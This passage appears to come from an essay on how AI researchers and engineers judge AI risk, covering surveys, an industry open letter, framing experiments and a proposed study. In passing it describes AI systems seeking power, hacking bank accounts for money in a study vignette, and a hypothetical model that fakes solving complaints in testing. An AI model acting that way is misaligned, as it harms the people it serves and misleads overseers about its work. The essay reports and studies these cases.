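The survey also listed eleven traits that some of the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043. Most respondents (82%) thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. So these researchers were more confident in expecting systems like Davis's fraudulent money-maker than systems that seek power, although seeking power is one unexpected way to achieve a goal.

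Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an evening event at Harvard answered a slightly changed version of the first question, and their average answer before it began was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on the subject are clearly not typical. Grace and colleagues received responses from about 15% of the researchers they contacted and found no sign of a large bias in who responded.

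Specialists in AI risk have given higher numbers than ordinary researchers, but for a much broader category of harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. If organizations take no new measures against AI risks, the experts on average saw a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe within five years, and a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks will. These numbers can't be compared with estimates of extinction, because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or financial losses of over $100 billion.

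### Why a top worry and a probability can differ

The most quoted result from O'Donovan and colleagues is that only 3.4% of the written answers named existential risk as the biggest worry about AI. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues present this result as a corrective to the attention extinction gets, and readers can easily read it as a refutation of the survey by Grace and colleagues.

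Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century and a 90% chance of damaging elections this decade. Asked the open question about their biggest worry, all of them might name elections, and nobody would mention existential risk. Their median answer to the probability question would still be 5%. Both results would be accurate, but a question about the top worry can't distinguish a risk that people consider impossible from one they usually rank second.

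People may also put a risk first because it is already happening, because it affects them, or because they could do something about it. Someone who multiplied probability by harm would rank extinction higher, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. Few respondents seem to have reasoned this way. We can't tell from the surveys whether they reject this way of ranking worries or wouldn't stand by the 5% if they had to act on it.

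The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted ranked people's overreliance on AI differently depending on the question. It came eighth out of 24 risks when they chose the three that concerned them most, but twentieth when they estimated how severe the harm would be. Some of the difference may arise because they chose their top concerns from the whole list but estimated severity only for risks in their own area of expertise.

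The 3.4% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues defined their categories. They counted separately worries about alignment and control (4.0%), people losing their power to AI (1.0%), and advanced AI in general (2.0%). The four categories add up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, but their combined share of answers is probably lower because some answers got several labels. Combining related categories could also make the large ones larger, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned some kind of bad or careless use.

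Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", but concludes that such fears are a small part of what researchers worry about. This conclusion is a fair reading of the answers. Karanam also found about the same share in academia and industry, so the survey provides no evidence that people who build products are less likely to name extinction first.

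Expectations about AGI made more difference. About 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Only 2% of the first group named hype, compared with 10% of the second. Gates found a similar pattern in the interviews. People who think the technology will stay limited worry, as Chollet did in 2017, that others will expect too much of it.

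### How few engineers the surveys reach, and what some of them signed

These surveys are mostly about academics. Among the studies that give people's sector, few include many respondents who work in companies:

| Study | Fieldwork | People | In industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews | February–March 2022 | 97 | 28, including 7 also in academia |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 | 22% |
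| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | At most 23% (includes government) |
| AAAI | 2024–2025 | 475 | 19% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | Probably 14 |

Even these people are mostly researchers who publish papers. Of the NLP researchers in industry, 62% described their jobs as publication-oriented. An engineer who builds a company's fraud detector and never writes a paper would not have received most of these questionnaires. Many people have that sort of engineer in mind when they talk about engineers who see AI as curve fitting.

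The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). All the signatories worked at companies building the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The count had reached 1,224 by the next day, when thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter warns that a much better future is "not guaranteed" and that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

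The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but they did not call for an immediate pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% could sign this as readily as someone who puts it at 50%, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Someone who mainly fears misuse could sign it too. The letter therefore doesn't contradict the finding that few researchers name extinction as their top worry. Two years of rapid progress also separate the letter from that finding.

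The letter counts against the idea that working closely with neural networks generally convinces people that there is nothing to fear. The signatories included senior executives as well as people who train these models, who presumably know how training works. But a letter is much weaker evidence of what a typical engineer thinks than a survey is, because it records only the people who agree. Signing was also probably easier at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed too. Nobody has published how many employees read the letter and decided not to sign.

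## Whether the framing causes the judgment

People in Field's small survey who expected future AIs to be tools also tended to worry less about catastrophe. The framing may explain this, if engineers learn that a network is a fitted function and conclude that it can't be very dangerous. But engineers who are already unworried may prefer that description because it fits how they feel. Both beliefs may also come from an engineer's work, employer or reading, without either affecting the other.

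Suppose we survey 100 engineers who build image classifiers and 100 who train game-playing agents. In the classifier group, 80 people call networks curve fitting, compared with 20 in the agent group. Whatever they call networks, 20% of the classifier group and 60% of the agent group worry about losing control of AI. If we combine the groups, 28% of the people who say "curve fitting" are worried, compared with 52% of the others. Despite this gap of 24 points, persuading an engineer to describe networks differently would not change how worried they are.

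### What else could link them

Gates's interviews suggest that subfield matters, and Field found more concern among people who knew safety vocabulary. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, so their concern may have led them to learn the vocabulary. People who think a technology could kill everyone may also refuse to work on it, which would leave less worried people in the field whether or not they see neural networks as curve fitting.

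Money could have a similar effect. O'Donovan and colleagues say we should be sceptical of risk assessments from people with a financial or political stake in a technology. They compared researchers at universities and companies because they expected employers' incentives to affect what researchers worry about, but about the same share of each group named existential risk.

The systems engineers work on may matter more than any of these factors. An engineer who maintains a fraud detector sees it output a score and stop. A colleague who works on a programming agent sees it run a command, fail and try another approach. The first may say "fitted model" and the second "agent", and each may be right about the system and its risks. They make a mistake only if they assume all other networks are like their own.

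### Changing only the words

Experiments can test whether a description itself has an effect, because researchers randomly assign which one each person reads. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing the curve-fitting framing, since one of its ten names for a decision-making system was "sophisticated statistical model". Each of the 397 participants, mostly from the UK, saw one name and rated what it brought to mind. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more human to them than most of the other names, and a statistical model seemed to have less potential than AI. They rated computer programs as easier to control than AI, but their control ratings for AI and the statistical model didn't clearly differ.

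The names made no detectable difference when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks, such as medical diagnosis. On a five-point scale, the estimated difference between ratings for AI and for the statistical model was 0.007. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human made people think of every system as "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 people read about a system making a decision that affected an employee called Chris. Of the six names for the system, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for fairness and trust when the system graded Chris's phone calls, and the worst when it assigned him maintenance work. So the name doesn't reassure people in every situation.

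Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked people in the US about risk more directly. They produced two versions of articles about language models. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other readers got articles about recommendation systems, also in two versions. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control. For language models alone, the result on losing control was inconclusive.

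Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, while the result on losing control was again inconclusive. The drop in confidence is the less reliable of the two changes, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. The questions may explain part of that drop.

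*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) had already found that describing two fictional products in human-like terms made no overall difference to how much 954 people trusted them. Emily Bender, one of the researchers, had helped coin the term "stochastic parrot" and so had no obvious reason to want that result.

Given these experiments, swapping a few words probably doesn't have a large immediate effect on what ordinary people think of AI. They are weaker evidence about engineers, who may hear the curve-fitting description throughout a degree and then use it at work for ten years. Hou and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might have effects that one reading session doesn't.

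### Words and what the system does

Describing a system as an agent often adds information about what it does. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), people read about a picture made with AI. In one version an artist used the AI as a tool, and in the other the AI was the artist. Readers of the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist.

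If engineers react the same way, calling a system a tool moves responsibility from the people who build it to the people who use it. Builders would then have a motive to call it a tool, however risky they thought it was. But Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions differed in both what the AI did and the language used, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, deliberately changed what the AI decided. In their story, much like Davis's example, an AI makes money by hacking bank accounts. People rated how far the user and the AI had caused the losses, from 0 to 100:

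| What the user decided | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the method | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Only the goal | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| Neither | 48.0 | 78.1 |

People's judgments changed most when the AI chose the method. The last version described the AI as wanting money in order to gain influence, but people considered it no more of a cause than when it had only chosen how to make money. This suggests that an accurate account of what a system decides affects people's judgments much more than human-like wording does, though people were judging blame for past harm, not forecasting risk.

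### The dispute over crime metaphors

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change a practical judgment is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on crime in an invented city. The report described crime as either a beast or a virus and was otherwise identical. Most people in both groups favoured law enforcement, but those who read about a virus were less likely to favour it and more likely to favour social reform. The idea is that people carry over a solution from the metaphor, since they would hunt a beast but look for the source of a virus.

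The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that it works by shaping how people understand what they read next. If this also applies to engineers, a description of networks they learned as students could matter more than one they hear after years of experience. Their 2013 paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported an effect even on people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

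Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphor (*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, 2014). They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and in two experiments they also asked people for their views before the reading. Support for enforcement rose after people read about crime, whichever version they saw. Without the neutral version and the earlier answers, researchers could have mistaken part of that rise for an effect of the beast metaphor.

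Their first three experiments would probably have detected a medium-sized effect, but each had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small one. They calculated that detecting a small effect would take at least 967 people, and recruited enough for the fourth experiment, which also found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then reported replicating their earlier results in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. If the effect exists, it is probably small and depends on details of the text, so the studies of crime metaphors are weak support for the idea that "curve fitting" makes engineers complacent.

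### How far an hour of argument moves people

A whole argument might affect risk judgments more than a single word does. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. One of Kestin's objections was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI.

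Soares and Kestin also ran the survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both before and after the event. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the middle ranges were 20 points wide. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer.

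Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% chose a higher range and nobody chose a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts chose a higher range, and two chose a lower one. People had started from similar estimates regardless of prior knowledge, so lower starting points don't explain the newcomers' larger shift.

This fits the idea that unfamiliarity explains some low estimates, and an hour of discussion may influence people more than the five-minute texts that had no detectable effect in Field's experiment. But the event had an alarming title, so engineers who think the subject is silly would mostly not have attended. There was no comparison group, people answered immediately afterwards, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The event also combined an argument, a persuasive speaker and a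 sympathetic audience, so it can't show whether anyone came to think of neural networks differently.

### The certainty trough

Working closely on a technology might make people less confident in it than those who only use or promote it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the people who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people who produce the knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain, because they know about the awkward test results and the assumptions behind the numbers. People one step away, who use or promote the technology, see only the finished results and are more confident. Outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise are also uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology therefore dips in the middle, and this dip is the trough.

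Some evidence about AI fits this pattern. More than a thousand people at the companies building the most advanced models signed the letter asking for tools to slow development. Among people further from that work, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in an earlier survey. But that difference would also appear if people liked a technology more the closer they were to it. To test for a trough, we need to compare people who train large models with engineers who build products on top of them, and the surveys include few of those engineers.

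People with little concern about disaster may also be uncertain about the risk. An estimate of 5% can mean anything from "between 4% and 6%" to "I have no idea", and someone who says 99% is very worried but also very certain. Because the main surveys mostly report single numbers, we can't use them to tell whether application engineers are more certain than the people who train models or only more optimistic.

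Closeness to a system doesn't always produce doubt, either. Nobody was closer to the checkers program than Samuel, and he was confident that it posed no danger. Myanna Lahsen interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings. Lahsen also found it hard to separate producers from users, because climate models are produced at several sites.

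AI has both problems. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third connect it to a hospital's records. Hospitals using Epic's sepsis model were better placed than Epic to see the model's failures.

### How a description could change the tests

A framing might affect an engineer's judgment by changing which tests the engineer runs, even if the words alone persuade nobody. Suppose a shop wants to use a language model to handle refunds. An engineer who thinks of it as a fitted model will check whether the training data cover all the common complaints, then compare its answers with those of human staff on 10,000 old requests kept out of training. One who thinks of it as an agent will give it long tasks in a simulated shop with a payment system and see what it does when a payment fails or when it could mark a complaint as solved without solving it.

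Suppose the model fakes a solution in 2% of long tasks. The first engineer will never see this, even after testing a million old requests, because each test ends after one answer. The second has a 33% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 long runs, and a 98% chance in 200. But the first engineer will probably notice if the training data contain no complaints in Spanish, while the second may not if all the simulated customers write in English.

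Each engineer could then honestly report finding no sign of the fault they missed. A clean result also makes the original description look right, so engineers run the same tests on the next project. This could produce a lasting link between framing and judgment even if nobody reasons that fitted functions are harmless.

Experiments on software design suggest that wording can affect technical work. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, asked postgraduates with at least a year of software development experience to design a health app from a list of 25 features. The features were labelled either "requirements" and worded with "shall", as in "The system shall measure calorie intake", or "ideas" and worded with "might". In the first experiment, with 42 people, judges who didn't know which list a design came from rated the "ideas" designs as more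 original and the "requirements" designs as more practical. A second experiment, with 34 people, compared ideas with requirements that were listed in order of priority, and supported the same conclusion.

The effects were fairly large, but the samples were small. The two briefs also gave different instructions, since "shall" states a requirement and "might" offers an idea that designers are free to drop. So Mohanani and colleagues showed that a small change in a brief can alter what people build, but not that it does so when both briefs give the same information.

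Workplace rules also limit how much an engineer's own view of AI can matter. If a company requires every model to pass the same data checks and long simulations, engineers will run them whatever they call the model. People who see AI as a tool can also ask for such tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### A study that could separate the explanations

To find out whether the framing causes the judgment, researchers would need to study working engineers and change one thing at a time. They could recruit 1,200 people through employers, with an invitation that mentioned software testing but not AI risk, so that it didn't attract mainly people with strong views. Several weeks before the experiment, participants would fill in a questionnaire about their field, employer, shares in AI companies, safety reading, current projects and how they think of neural networks. The delay would make the questions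 less likely to affect the results.

Each engineer would then get the same technical documents about an AI system, with a covering page that called it either a fitted statistical model, an agent or simply a system. For half the engineers, the system would give single answers, and for the other half it would carry out long tasks. This would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of what the system does, which Epstein and colleagues could not do.

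With 400 people for each description, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two descriptions, which is usually considered small. Recruiting that many people would be hard but realistic. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about 250 AI researchers answered each of two forms of a question, and O'Donovan and colleagues reached several thousand.

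Before seeing any tests, the engineers would draw up their own plan for assessing the risks, as 21 students and researchers did in *RiskLens* (2026). They would divide ten hours among data checks, tests on held-out examples and long simulations. After running the tests, they would estimate the chance of a serious accident in the first year, with a range showing their certainty, and write to a manager about whether to release the system. Technical workers did a similar writing task in *RiskRAG* (2025), which compared two kinds of risk report.

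Half of the engineers would choose their own tests, and the rest would all run the same ones. If a description affects risk estimates by changing which tests engineers choose, it should affect the estimates of the first group but not the second. Reliably detecting this difference would take several times as many people, unless the effect were large.

The researchers could also test whether judgments of danger affect how people describe the system. Participants would read about the same mistake by the same system, but in one version it would cost a customer £50 and in the other it would kill a patient. They would then describe the system to a new colleague in one sentence. The seriousness of the outcome is not evidence of how the system works, so if more people called it an agent after reading about the death, their judgment of the danger would be affecting their description.

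An hour in an experiment can't reproduce years in a job, so the researchers would also follow engineers who move between teams. Some companies rotate new engineers through several teams, and a random order would show what working on agents does to people who had previously built classifiers. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | New description, same system | Same mistake, worse outcome | Move to a team that builds agents |
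|---|---|---|---|
| The framing shapes the judgment | Risk estimate changes | Description stays the same | Risk estimate changes only if the description does |
| The judgment selects the framing | Risk estimate stays the same | Description changes | Description changes only if the risk estimate does |
| Both come from the work | Risk estimate stays the same | Description stays the same | Both change |

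If more than one explanation is partly right, the results would fall between the rows. The researchers could also plant two faults in the system, a gap in the training data and a tendency to cheat on long tasks. They would then know whether a description made engineers more or less accurate, as well as more or less worried.
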